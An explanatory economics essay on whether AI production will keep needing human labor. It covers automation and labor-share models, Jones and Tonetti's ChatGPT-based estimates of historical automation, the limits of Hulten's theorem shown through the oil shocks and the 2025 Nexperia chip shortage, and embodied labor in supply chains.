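Aghion and colleagues assume a speed for automation. In *Data-Driven Automation*, the MIT economists Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) instead make the speed depend on data. Each time a person or a machine does a task, it produces data that make machines better at that task. The returns to data diminish at a rate set by a parameter η between 0 and 1. At η = 0.2, the value in their simulations, doubling the data for a task makes machines about 15% more productive at it. Firms assign each task to machines or people, whichever is cheaper.

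If automation in this economy stopped permanently at 90%, data would keep improving the machines at the tasks they already did, as in the first three rows of the earlier table. With σ below 1, labor's share of income would then approach 100%. But in this economy, people doing the last 10% of tasks also produce data, so machines slowly get better at those tasks, while labor gets so expensive that even a mediocre machine becomes worth using. Machines end up doing almost everything, and their share of income approaches 100%. So when nearly all tasks are automated, labor's share can approach either 100% or zero, depending on whether automation stops there or continues.

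The formulas also explain why labor's share falls here but not in Aghion and colleagues' steady simulation. In the long run, the fraction of tasks that people do falls roughly tenfold for each tenfold rise in machine productivity. At σ = 0.5, keeping labor's share constant would take about a hundredfold rise in machine productivity for each tenfold fall in that fraction.

The fraction of tasks left to people falls slowly, though, as a power of time. At η = 0.2, each halving eventually requires the economy to reach 16 times its age at the previous halving. One of the simulations slows noticeably once machines do about 95% of the tasks. Wages rise at first and then stop growing. If firms can accumulate more machines, output instead explodes and automation is complete within a finite time.

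The results change once σ exceeds 1/η, which is 5 in the simulations. If tasks also differ enough in how much machines gain from data, machines are used mainly for the tasks they already do well, and the share of tasks automated never gets close to 100%. Machines' share of income still approaches 100%, and wages grow without limit.

Farboodi and colleagues assume that more data makes machines better at a task without limit. This seems plausible for answering customers' emails but less so for repairing a rare type of transformer that fails once in ten years, because there will be little data on it for a long time. They acknowledge that current AI cannot do some tasks at all and suggest that people could first produce training data for these separately. Once that works, the tasks left to people in their model are ones that people do more cheaply, and machines could do them at a higher cost.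 If machines did 95% of the tasks in an economy and people did the rest only because they were cheaper, the economy could survive losing its workers, although it might have the same labor share as an economy that could not.

### Freed time and O-ring jobs

The remaining human tasks can also become more valuable because people do them better. This possibility goes back to Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which takes its name from the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model a product requires n tasks, and the quality q of each is the fraction of the product's value that survives it. Apart from capital and scale, output is the product of all these qualities:

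q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a product requires 20 tasks and each is done at a quality of 0.99, the product keeps 82% of its value. If each is done at 0.95, it keeps only 36%. A firm can't make up for poor quality by hiring more workers, just as a restaurant can't replace a good chef with two mediocre ones.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker with a fixed number of hours. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay on their model, sets out the steps. A worker divides h hours evenly among n tasks and achieves a quality of a·h/n on each, where a is the worker's productivity. Machines then take over k of the tasks at quality θ, and the worker divides the same hours among the other n−k. Output rises if

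θ^k·(a·h/(n−k))^(n−k) > (a·h/n)^n

Suppose a worker divides a 40-hour week equally among ten tasks, and four hours' work on a task produces a quality of 1. Output is the product of the ten qualities, so it also starts at 1. If machines take over five tasks at quality θ, the worker can spend eight hours on each of the other five, which doubles their quality. Output is then (2θ)^5, which exceeds 1 if the machines are more than half as good as the worker was. If machines take over nine tasks, the worker spends all 40 hours on the last one and its quality rises tenfold, but the machines must be at least 77% as good as the worker was to keep output from falling.

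Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and more on a difficult negotiation. The mechanism fits work where extra attention keeps improving the result, such as legal strategy or diagnosis. It fits much of the physical work in the AI production stack less well, since a technician with 40 hours to replace a pump won't do it ten times better than one with four.

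Both mechanisms can raise the pay of the people who remain, but for different reasons. The Baumol effect works through prices. If the software that reads a data center's sensor logs gets cheaper, the technician accounts for a larger share of the cost of cooling, even if the technician's work doesn't change. The focus mechanism requires that work to change. If the software frees ten hours, and the technician uses them to check pumps more carefully so that fewer fail, the human work becomes better as well as relatively more expensive. The mechanisms also differ in how far better machines can raise output. In the O-ring model, task qualities multiply, so better machines raise output without limit, as they do when σ is 1, but a botched human task can still reduce it to zero.

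Neither mechanism guarantees that the work stays with people, and a person's remaining work could be most valuable just before a firm automates it. The essay on the O-ring model argues that firms have the strongest incentive to automate the last human task in a job. A firm that spends $10 million to automate one of a worker's 20 tasks must still pay the worker, but if that task is the only one left, the firm saves the whole salary. The essay therefore presents truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, as a greater concern than management consultants, who do seven or eight different things and look more exposed to AI.

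### Abundance at a small share of cost

AI can change a lot despite the Baumol effect. Machines can account for a shrinking share of cost because they have become so productive. Between the first and third rows of the earlier table, the amount of work in each machine task rises from 10 to 900, while the machines' share of cost falls from 90% to 9%. If each task were a separate product, people would have 90 times as much of most of them. The standard historical example is artificial light, which became so cheap that it now barely registers in GDP, though hardly anyone would call it unimportant.

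Growth figures can mislead in the same way. Statisticians usually weight each product's growth by its share of spending. If computer programs become almost free while houses stay hard to build, nearly all spending may go to houses. Measured growth may then approach zero even as the number of programs grows rapidly. People in that economy could still be far richer than we are.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks bottlenecks will keep AI from transforming living standards. But it doesn't help us tell whether AI needs human workers, because doing more of one essential task can't make up for not doing another at all.

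A related objection, more relevant to dependence, is that human work can become easier to replace, and firms will spend more on ways to avoid it as it gets more expensive. Baumol acknowledged that broadcasting and recordings had become close substitutes for live music. Engineers could build data centers with enough spare pumps that nobody had to replace a broken one for years, or design cables that a simple robot could join. Such changes would reduce the need for people even if no machine ever learned to do the original job. The Baumol effect makes these changes more profitable, but their timing also depends on how hard they are to engineer, which labor's share of cost doesn't measure.

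## Automated tasks and labor's income in US industries since 1950

Automating more tasks raises machines' share of income, while improving the machines lowers it. To find out which effect has been stronger, an economist needs to know the share of tasks automated and labor's share of income in the same industry over several decades. Jones and Tonetti have made the main attempt to combine these measures. Their results changed a good deal between the January and March 2026 versions of their paper, and they warn on the cover of the March version that the results may change again.

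Labor's share of income is easier to measure than the share of tasks automated, because official US accounts show how each industry's income divides between workers and the owners of capital. Jones and Tonetti use these accounts for private business from 1950 to 2023, farming from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017: computers and electronics, motor vehicles, retail, and software (which includes other publishing).

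No statistical office records which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the historical literature, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They asked it for 100 to 150 tasks in each sector. Each task had to be essential, be something people could in principle do, and exist both in 1950 and today. Examples from the car industry include engine assembly and windshield installation. ChatGPT then judged how far machines had taken over each task at ten-year intervals, giving a percentage for tasks that were only partly automated. The automation share is the unweighted average over all the tasks.

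| Sector | Year | Tasks automated | Labor's share of value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 33% | 65% |
| Private business | 1975 | 55% | 67% |
| Private business | 2000 | 72% | 67% |
| Private business | 2023 | 81% | 58% |
| Retail | 2017 | about 50% | 74% |
| Computers and electronics | 2017 | over 85% | 54% |

Between 1950 and 2000, machines took over more than half of the tasks that people in private business still did in 1950, and labor's share of income rose slightly. Since 2000, that share has fallen by nine percentage points, although automation has been slightly slower. At least on these numbers, faster automation can't explain the fall.

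Labor's share is lower in computers than in retail, as one would expect from the automation shares. But farming doesn't fit the pattern. It has a lower automation share than computers, yet farm labor received only about 35% of value added in 2021, probably in part because income from land counts as capital income.

The figures for private business also obscure some changes within industries. IEA (2025), a lecture for the International Economic Association, shows that labor's share fell markedly in US manufacturing, retail and wholesale trade between 1980 and 2020. It fell less in the economy as a whole because activity shifted toward labor-intensive industries.

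### If automation had stopped in 1950

Jones and Tonetti think labor's share held up because the two effects nearly canceled. To separate them, they calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving at their actual pace but had taken over no more tasks after 1950. Combine harvesters already threshed grain that year, while typists and elevator operators still had jobs. Without further automation, threshing would have kept getting cheaper, and firms would still be paying typists and elevator operators. By 2023 nearly all income would have gone to labor.

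The next table shows the result for each sector. Its last column gives the loss in total factor productivity growth, the output growth that additional labor and capital don't explain.

| Sector | Automation stops in | Actual labor share in final year | Labor share without further automation | Productivity growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 58% | nearly 100% | 87% |
| Farming | 1950 | 35% | 87% | 28% |
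| Computers | 1987 | 54% | 97% | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 48% | 84% | 57% |
| Retail | 1987 | 74% | 98% | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 54% | 90% | 50% |

The last two columns are lower bounds. For a single industry, the calculation of the labor share is fairly simple. Let s be capital's share of income, so that capital earns R = s/(1−s) dollars for every dollar that labor earns, and let x be the automation rate. Without further automation, capital would have earned at most

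R · exp(−∫ (x/s) dt)

In the computer industry, capital earned 85 cents per dollar of labor income in 2017. Over the previous 30 years, the automation rate (x) averaged 4.2% a year and capital's share (s) averaged 41%, so x/s was about 10% a year. Compounded over 30 years, that rate reduces the 85 cents to about 4 cents. Jones and Tonetti's more detailed calculation gives just over 3 cents.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, doesn't appear in this formula. Jones and Tonetti lowered σ from 0.5 in January to 0.3 in March, and the labor shares for individual industries without further automation didn't change. Those shares depend heavily on the automation rate. If the true rate in computers was only half of what ChatGPT's answers imply, then without further automation capital would have earned about 18 cents per dollar of labor income, and labor's share would have been 85% instead of 97%. That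 is still far above the actual 54%, so even with an error this large, the conclusion would still be that automation held labor's share down.

### How the growth result depends on ChatGPT

The result for productivity growth is much more fragile because it depends on an estimate of how much faster machines improve than people do, which Jones and Tonetti infer in several steps.

In private business, labor productivity, adjusted for labor's share of income, grew by 2.3% a year. Automation contributed x/(1−σ), or 1.7%/0.7, which is about 2.4% a year, by letting workers concentrate on fewer tasks. This leaves −0.1% for people getting better at their tasks and for everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. But total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year, so improving machines must account for the rest. Since capital's share of cost averaged 35%, machines must have improved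 about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

Jones and Tonetti find it plausible that people have hardly improved. They doubt, for example, that today's college graduates are much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

If the automation rate was only half as high, however, the ability to concentrate on fewer tasks explains growth of just 1.2% a year. Improvements in people and other sources then explain 1.1%, and the machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the growth lost in this case, but with so small a lead, their method would attribute only about 3% of productivity growth since 1950 to automation, instead of 87%.

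In software, half of ChatGPT's rate implies that machines improved one percentage point a year more slowly than people. This is hard to believe of an industry that runs on computers, so the halved rate seems too low, at least for software.

Changing σ matters less. With ChatGPT's automation rate, the loss in private business is 57% of productivity growth at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5. A loss above 100% means productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because a review of many studies found an elasticity between capital and labor of about that level. Other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These estimates are upper limits for σ because they can also reflect firms replacing labor with capital by automating more tasks, which σ excludes.

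All of this also assumes that the tasks firms automate take at least as much labor as the average task people still do. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as complex calculation, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. The machines' lead would be smaller if firms had instead automated the tasks that took the least labor, or if the automation rate were lower.

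Jones and Tonetti call their measurement, which relies on ChatGPT's judgments, "heroic", and in January they named it as the main weakness in their results. They plan to repeat it many times to get margins of error, which they don't have yet. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the slides for a January talk, mentions Google's Gemini as a check but reports no separate results from it.

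The instructions are also a bit rough. For the car industry, Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to consider what fraction of *farms* have automated each task, presumably because they adapted the instructions from the farming version. A likelier source of error is that histories of technology cover new machines more than the firms that didn't buy them, which could lead a language model to date automation too early.

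### Rival accounts of the same history

Benjamin Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, describe a "tug of war" between automation and better machines. They infer the automation share and the productivity of machines from industry data, assuming that nothing else raises productivity. Unlike Charles Jones and Tonetti, they don't need anyone to judge which tasks are automated.

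Jones and Tonetti report that, by this method, the average productivity of machines in US manufacturing has hardly grown since 1960. That is far from machines improving at least three percentage points a year faster than people. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because each newly automated task can lower the average if machines are only just good enough at it. But if machines improved so little at their existing tasks, keeping labor's share of income stable would have taken less automation, and stopping automation would have raised that share by less.

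Labor's share may also have held up because people gained new tasks, a factor Acemoğlu and Restrepo emphasize. They infer from industry data that over roughly the three decades before 2019, automation displaced workers faster than before, especially in manufacturing, while new tasks made up for less of the loss. This fits the fall in labor's share since 2000 better than a slight slowdown in automation does.

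Jones and Tonetti can't test this explanation, because every task on their lists had to exist in 1950. They treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks, so a tractor with GPS is another way to till the soil. This keeps their lists comparable over time, but the 81% for 2023 is therefore a share of the kinds of work that existed in 1950. If many people now do work that no one did then, machines do less than 81% of today's tasks.

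### Infinitely productive machines

Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if machines suddenly became infinitely productive at some tasks while the amount of work on all other tasks stayed the same. If the automated tasks make up a share s of total cost beforehand, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. Labor receives around two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of labor's share pays for cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. The table shows the results of their formula for software, for cognitive work, and for a case in which the automated tasks make up half of all costs.

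| Share of cost automated | Gain at σ = 0.2 | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti estimate an 18% gain from automating cognitive work at σ = 0.3, slightly below what the formula yields. In January, with σ at 0.5, they put the gain at 50%. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), in Jones's summer article AI replaces all cognitive labor, now counted as half of all inputs, and GDP rises by 19%, which matches σ = 0.2. This gain is close to the 18% estimate, even though Jones assumed that AI could do much more, because σ was lower.

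These gains are small for infinite productivity, but the formula probably underestimates them. It leaves out the further increase in output if the accountants and programmers whose work disappears move into the remaining jobs, as well as any new ideas that AI might produce.

If people keep 5% of the tasks forever and machines become infinitely productive at the other 95%, output rises to 20 times its original level when σ is 0.5, as in the kitchen with 20 tasks, but only to about 3.6 times when σ is 0.3. Labor's share of income approaches 100%. From then on, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year.

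### Three futures that look alike for 75 years

Jones and Tonetti then let automation produce new ideas, which lead to better machines and more automation. They simulate three futures. In one, machines eventually do every task, and labor's share of income falls to zero. In another, people keep 3% of the tasks forever, and labor's share rises to 100%. In the baseline, people do a shrinking fraction of tasks that never reaches zero, and labor's share stays at about 63%.

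If machines keep improving at the pace they have in private business, GDP per person follows almost the same path in all three futures for the next 75 years. In 2060 it is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. It would therefore be hard to tell from growth whether an economy will eventually do without human labor or always need it.

Growth rises much faster if machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, approaching 10% a year by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Slides Jones presented in May 2026 give a figure of 13% for growth in 2040 in this scenario.

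Critics mostly object to these forecasts, not the history. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers the method very reasonable for measuring how much past growth came from automation. But in the simulations, new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, whereas Coey expects firms to direct research at whatever limits their output. The simulations also assign each task to either a machine or a person, so AI can't help an electrician work faster. Adding directed research or AI assistance to the simulations would make the last human tasks less of a constraint, but only directed research would make the electrician unnecessary.

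Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that the history is out of date because the data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much. The blog's author expects robots that can do general labor about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Weak links would still limit growth after that, but they would mostly be things like energy rather than human labor. The date for robots looks early, given how many industry would have to build, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because a low σ makes human labor a constraint only while there is an essential task that machines can't do.

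It also matters which tasks people keep. Jones and Tonetti list some that seem likely to stay with people for at least several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. These tasks could support labor's share of income for a long time, but rewiring is the only one a data center clearly needs.

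## Why labor's share of cost does not measure how much labor is needed

In US private business, labor's share of income fell from 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023. It is tempting to conclude that firms need people less than they used to, and that if the share ever fell to 5%, they would hardly need people at all. The argument has four steps:

1. Firms hire until one more hour of work adds only as much to output as it costs, so pay reflects what the last hour adds.
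2. Labor's share of cost therefore gives the damage from a small loss of labor. At a share of 58%, losing 1% of labor lowers output by 0.58%.
3. When labor's share falls, losing 1% of labor does less damage than before.
4. Losing all labor does about 100 times as much damage as losing 1% of it.

If labor's share of cost is 5%, losing 1% of workers lowers output by roughly 0.05%. Economists have a theorem supporting this estimate, but it applies only to small changes. Multiplying by 100 to estimate the effect of losing every worker would wrongly imply that the economy could keep 95% of its output.

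### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten published a general result about small changes in productivity. If Y is total output, A is one industry's productivity and λ is that industry's sales divided by GDP, then

ΔY/Y ≈ λ · ΔA/A

If oil sales equal 2% of GDP and oil producers start getting 1% less oil from the same inputs, GDP falls by 0.02%. The theorem also applies to the supply of labor, where λ is labor's share of income.

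Nothing else matters, not even how many industries use oil or whether they could switch to coal. In *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, Baqaee (2025) attributes this to competition. In a perfectly competitive market, every buyer values the last barrel they buy at its price, so when a little oil disappears, the loss is the same whoever goes without it.

Real markets are not perfectly competitive, so even the first step of the argument is unreliable. Baqaee describes research on Belgian manufacturers whose unit costs rose by about 0.3% for each 1% of suppliers they lost. Under perfect competition, those costs wouldn't have risen at all. An employer with few rivals may also pay workers less than the value of their last hour of work, and labor's share would then understate the damage from even a small loss of labor.

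A more serious problem is that the theorem covers only small changes. Prices reflect what one more unit is worth, which can be very different from what all the units are worth together. Water is cheap, even though nobody can live without it, because another liter is worth little to somebody who has plenty.

The next table shows how much output falls when some workers are removed from the economy in which machines do 90% of the tasks and labor earns 10% of income. It compares the simple prediction, labor's share times the fraction of workers lost, with the actual loss at three values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

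| Workers lost | Simple prediction | Output lost at σ = 0.5 | Output lost at σ = 1 | Output lost at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% | 21% | 13% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 91% | 37% | 17% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 19% |

If the economy loses 1% of its workers, the prediction is right whatever σ is. If everybody leaves, the economy loses either all of its output or about a fifth of it, depending on σ, even though labor's share was 10% beforehand in both cases. An economist who knew only the share could not tell which loss to expect.

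### Electricity and Walmart

Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, illustrate the problem by comparing Walmart and electricity production, which each have sales equal to about 4% of US GDP. According to Hulten's theorem, a 1% drop in productivity at either would lower GDP by about 0.04%. But if Walmart closed, most of its customers would shop somewhere else, while closing the power stations would shut down nearly everything else in the economy.

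In a 2013 speech at the International Monetary Fund, reproduced in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must-Read*, the economist Larry Summers mocked the view that an input's share of the economy shows how much it is needed. He imagined economists explaining that electricity is only 4% of the economy, so losing 80% of it couldn't possibly reduce output by more than about 3%. Summers called this "stupid". It is the same calculation as in the fourth step above, applied to electricity instead of labor.

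Baqaee and Farhi also compared industries in a model based on US data. Oil and gas has a similar sales share to retail, so small disruptions to either do about the same damage. Large disruptions to oil and gas do much more damage than large disruptions to retail, partly because nearly every industry uses energy and firms find it harder to replace an input than shoppers do to replace a product. (In the model, σ is 0.9 for consumers choosing among products, 0.5 between labor and purchased inputs, and close to zero among purchased inputs.) The oil industry also buys relatively little from other industries, so sending it more supplies does little to restore production.

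The ranking of industries by importance can even depend on the size of the disruption. Construction is a larger industry than oil and gas, and a small setback in construction does more harm, but a very large setback does more harm in oil and gas. A ranking of industries or jobs by share of cost could therefore be accurate for small losses and wrong for the large ones that matter here.

When inputs are complements, large losses do more harm, and large gains less good, than the theorem predicts. This is why, as Jones points out, damaging a single weak link can do so much harm.

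The harm from losing workers also depends on whether others can replace them. In Baqaee and Farhi's model, disruptions do less harm if labor can move between industries. If a tenth of the technicians who repair power lines quit, utilities could retrain electricians from other industries. But if people left the AI production stack altogether, there would be no workers to retrain, and machines would have to take over all their jobs at once.

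### The oil shocks of the 1970s

Oil provides a historical test. In 1972 a barrel cost about $3.50. The price peaked at $37 in 1980, after two rounds of supply restrictions by OPEC, the exporting countries' cartel, followed by the Iranian revolution and Iraq's invasion of Iran. Oil sales rose from about 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980.

Baqaee and Farhi estimate that by 1980 oil production was 13% below its earlier trend. If oil's 1972 share of 1.8% had applied throughout, this would have lowered world output by 1.8% × 13%, or 0.23%. But each barrel lost did more damage than the one before, because oil had become scarcer. To allow for this, they use the average of the shares before and after the shock, 1.8% and 7.6%, which is 4.7%. The estimated loss is then 0.61% of world output, almost three times as much.

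Baqaee and Farhi acknowledge that the size of the shock is uncertain, but it doesn't affect the ratio between the two estimates. The averaging method works for a 13% shortfall because oil's share could be observed at the start and end of the shortfall. The method should not be applied to a complete loss of oil, because nobody has observed the share with almost no oil left.

### Cheap inputs that production still needs

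An input's share can fall while firms use more of it, as has happened with computers. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Few businesses could operate without computers today, so this fall of almost a third does not mean that businesses depend on them less. Jones and Tonetti point to the rapid fall in the price of computing power, which, with σ below 1, lowers the share even as the number of computers grows.

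The same thing can happen to labor. In the earlier example, automating more tasks cut labor's share of cost from 91% to 8%, yet production would still have stopped without people.

A part that costs very little can still disrupt production when it is missing. In late September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and China responded by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes at its plant in Dongguan. These simple chips are used in things like brakes and electric windows. They cost "fractions of a penny each", according to The Jerusalem Post, but the shortage forced Nissan and Honda to cut production.

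Cars often contain hundreds of Nexperia parts (S&P Global, 2025). Even at a full cent each, 500 of them would add only $5 to the cost of a car. Yet Honda (2025) reported making 53,646 vehicles in North America that November, 61% fewer than a year earlier. The shortage probably accounts for most of the drop, since Honda's output there had been down only 3% in the first ten months of the year. Honda's worldwide production fell by 33.7% that November, which Jiji Press' *Japan Automakers' Global Production Down 6.4 Pct in Nov* attributes to the missing chips.

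WardsAuto reported that Honda cut its annual forecast for North America by 110,000 vehicles. Honda expected the shortage to lower its profit by 150 billion yen, or about $1 billion, according to World Auto Forum's *Honda cuts annual operating profit outlook on EV cost hit*. That is about $9,000 for each missing vehicle, due to a lack of parts worth a few dollars.

Other companies make equivalent chips, and a carmaker can switch to them without a major redesign. But suppliers often solder the chips onto larger components, and any replacement needs months of testing. One person in the industry expected testing and approvals to take up to a year. Since the 2011 earthquake in Japan, Toyota has told its suppliers to keep several months' worth of chips in stock, so it was better prepared. How much a carmaker loses therefore depends on its stocks and on how quickly it can switch, neither of which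 much affects the chip's price in normal times.

The case is extreme and lasted only weeks. The chips were essential to Honda in November 2025, but it could presumably manage without Nexperia if it had a year or two to adjust. Similarly, machines may be able to take over some human work in the AI production stack after a year but not after a week. Labor's share of cost wouldn't distinguish that work from jobs that no machine can do at all.

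### A high labor share in an economy that doesn't need workers

Conversely, a high labor share does not prove that production needs people. Suppose machines run every farm, factory and data center without human help, and food, electricity and computing are almost free. People might then spend most of their money on human teachers, live music and restaurants with human waiters because they like them. Labor's share of income could be 80%. If all the musicians and waiters quit, people would lose services they enjoy, but the farms, factories and data centers would keep running.

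Demand for status can have the same effect. If a famous tailor makes suits for only 50 customers, machines can't create more places on the list, because customers value a place for its exclusivity. As the customers get richer, they bid more for the same 50 places, so the tailor's income grows even though the amount of tailoring stays the same and the machines don't depend on it to operate.

Leaving such services out and calculating labor's share only within the AI production stack reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. US rules require licensed operators at the controls of a nuclear reactor, and would still require them if software could run the reactor better. The operators' pay would then count toward labor's share of the cost of power, although the reactor could physically run without them.

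Slow economic growth is not good evidence of dependence on human labor either. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, describes an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and performances grow by only 1% a year. As food becomes more abundant, people spend nearly all their money on quartets. Measured growth is weighted by spending, so it falls toward 1%, even though people have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and music as well.

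It makes no difference to this calculation who grows the food or plays the violin. Suppose robots do all the work, and every year they make twice as much of everything that existed before. These products have become so cheap that they account for just 1% of spending. The other 99% goes to newer products, such as medical treatments, whose output grows by 0.5% a year. Measured growth is then

1% × 100% + 99% × 0.5% ≈ 1.5%

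That is an ordinary figure for a rich country today. No human bottleneck would be holding the economy back, though an economist might look for one.

Baumol's stagnant sector already exists when the rest of the economy speeds up, but in Trammell's examples the slow product can be one that nobody has invented yet. Trammell suggests that new products might grow slowly because a longer list of products spreads research more thinly and because producers have had less practice with the latest ones. Trammell concludes that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse. If that is right, GDP could grow slowly even with self-sufficient AI.

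### When a change in the share does reveal need

A good defense of cost shares is that we should look at how they change when supply tightens. Oil's low share in 1972 was little evidence of how much the world needed it, but the fourfold rise in that share by 1980 strongly suggested that the need was great. Baqaee regards such changes as the key statistic for large disruptions, because whatever makes an input's share rise when it becomes scarce also makes losing it so damaging.

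This also works for labor. If half the workers leave the economy in the earlier table, labor's share rises from 10% to 18% when σ is 0.5, stays at 10% when σ is 1, and falls to 7% when σ is 2. With a single elasticity throughout the economy, Baqaee and Farhi's formula for a small change in the supply of an input with share s is

Δs ≈ (1 − 1/σ) · s · (1 − s) · (percentage change in supply)

When s is 10%, a 1% loss of workers raises labor's share by 0.09 percentage points if σ is 0.5 and by 0.21 points if σ is 0.3. An economist can therefore calculate σ from the fall in labor supply and the rise in labor's share, at least for changes of that size.

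Suppose a region has 100 people who splice high-voltage cable, each earning $100,000 a year, and ten of them retire. If the utilities barely need these workers because they can get the work done in other ways, pay might rise to only $105,000, and total pay would fall from $10 million to $9.45 million. If the utilities have no good alternative, they might bid pay up to $130,000, and total pay would rise to $11.7 million. If nothing else changes, the first outcome implies a σ of about 2.2 and the second about 0.4.

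The test requires a fall in the supply of splicers, because it is meant to show what companies would do with fewer of them. If pay and the number of splicers both rise because companies are building more data centers, that is only evidence of how much companies want to build.

An input's share of cost also depends on how long people have had to adjust to a shortage. Oil's share of world GDP had returned to its 1972 level by 1986, partly because people had adapted and partly because Saudi Arabia had flooded the market with cheap oil. A share measured in the first months of a shortage will usually exaggerate how much production needs the input in the long run.

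A constant share is the hardest result to interpret. At σ = 1, labor's share stays the same as workers leave, but output still falls to zero once they have all gone. So a constant share isn't good evidence of independence, though a rising share is good evidence of need. A falling share suggests that substitutes are available, but only over the range of workforce sizes observed. Utilities that coped easily without ten of their 100 splicers might be unable to cope without the other 90.

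### What wages in the AI production stack could show

Wages can put a lower limit on the cost of replacing people. A firm will not keep paying a technician $300,000 a year if a machine can do the same job for $200,000. So if pay for a job in a chip factory rose to $300,000 and stayed there, either no machine could do the job or the machine would cost more than that, unless a law or a union required a person to do it. A low wage is much less informative, because the same factory might employ a cleaner at $40,000 either because a robot would cost $45,000 or because no robot can do the work at any price.

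Wage data are most useful when something unrelated to AI reduces the supply of workers, such as a strike, a change in visa rules or a wave of retirements. Researchers could then see which jobs account for a larger share of costs as they become harder to fill. They could also compare the effects of similar shortages in different years. If losing 10% of technicians raised the pay of the others by 30% in 2026 but a similar loss raised it by only 5% in 2030, firms would probably have found substitutes. That would be better evidence of falling dependence on human labor than a year-to-year fall in labor's share.

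Pay may react slowly to a shortage of workers, especially where long contracts fix it, so the shortage could appear first as unfilled vacancies or idle machines. Researchers would therefore also need data on output, just as Honda's production figures are a better guide to the importance of Nexperia's chips than the chips' price is.

The method will tend to miss essential jobs that are easy to fill. One European carmaker didn't normally arrange alternative supplies of Nexperia chips because they seemed so cheap and available. Similarly, if plenty of people can drive a forklift, a chip factory's forklift drivers will earn little and rarely be in short supply, so nobody will have much reason to study what happens without them.

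The payrolls of data centers and chip factories would also omit many of the workers they depend on. The people who mine the quartz, make the spare parts and drive the trucks mostly work for other companies, so their pay appears in a data center's accounts only as part of the price of what it buys.

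## Human labor embodied in the supply chain

A data center could have robots do all its repairs, employ nobody, and still depend on many people at its suppliers and at their suppliers. Many industries already rely on their suppliers' workers in a somewhat similar way. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy*, $1 million of spending on electricity in the United States supports about one job at power companies and four at their suppliers.

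Embodied labor counts the work of all these people. It includes an industry's direct labor, the time its own workers spend on each unit of output, and the labor that went into its inputs, however far back. A shortage of cable splicers that drives up their wages can raise labor's share of cost, but it doesn't raise embodied labor, which is measured in hours rather than pay.

### Adding up the hours

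Suppose an economy makes computing, chips and power. Nobody works in computing, but each unit of it uses up 0.4 chips and 0.3 units of power. People work in the other two industries, which also buy from each other because chip factories use power and power plants use chips in their control systems.

| Used up per unit of output | Computing | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of direct labor | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
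| Units of computing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Units of power | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

One way to find the human work behind a unit of computing is to trace its supply chain back in rounds. Making the 0.4 chips takes 0.08 hours of work and generating the 0.3 units of power takes 0.03, for a total of 0.11 hours. Making those chips also used 0.08 units of power, and generating the 0.3 units of power used up 0.03 chips. Producing these inputs took another 0.014 hours. The next round adds 0.0022 hours and the one after that 0.0003. The total approaches 0.127 hours.

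A formula gives the same result in one step. Let l be the row of direct labor in the table, and let A be the three rows below it, which form a square matrix of inputs. Multiplying l by A gives the labor in each product's immediate inputs, and multiplying by A again goes back another round. Embodied labor, v, is therefore

v = l + lA + lA² + lA³ + … = l(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. This works like the sum 1 + x + x² + …, which equals 1/(1 − x) when x is between 0 and 1. In the example, v is 0.127 hours for computing, 0.224 for a chip and 0.122 for a unit of power.

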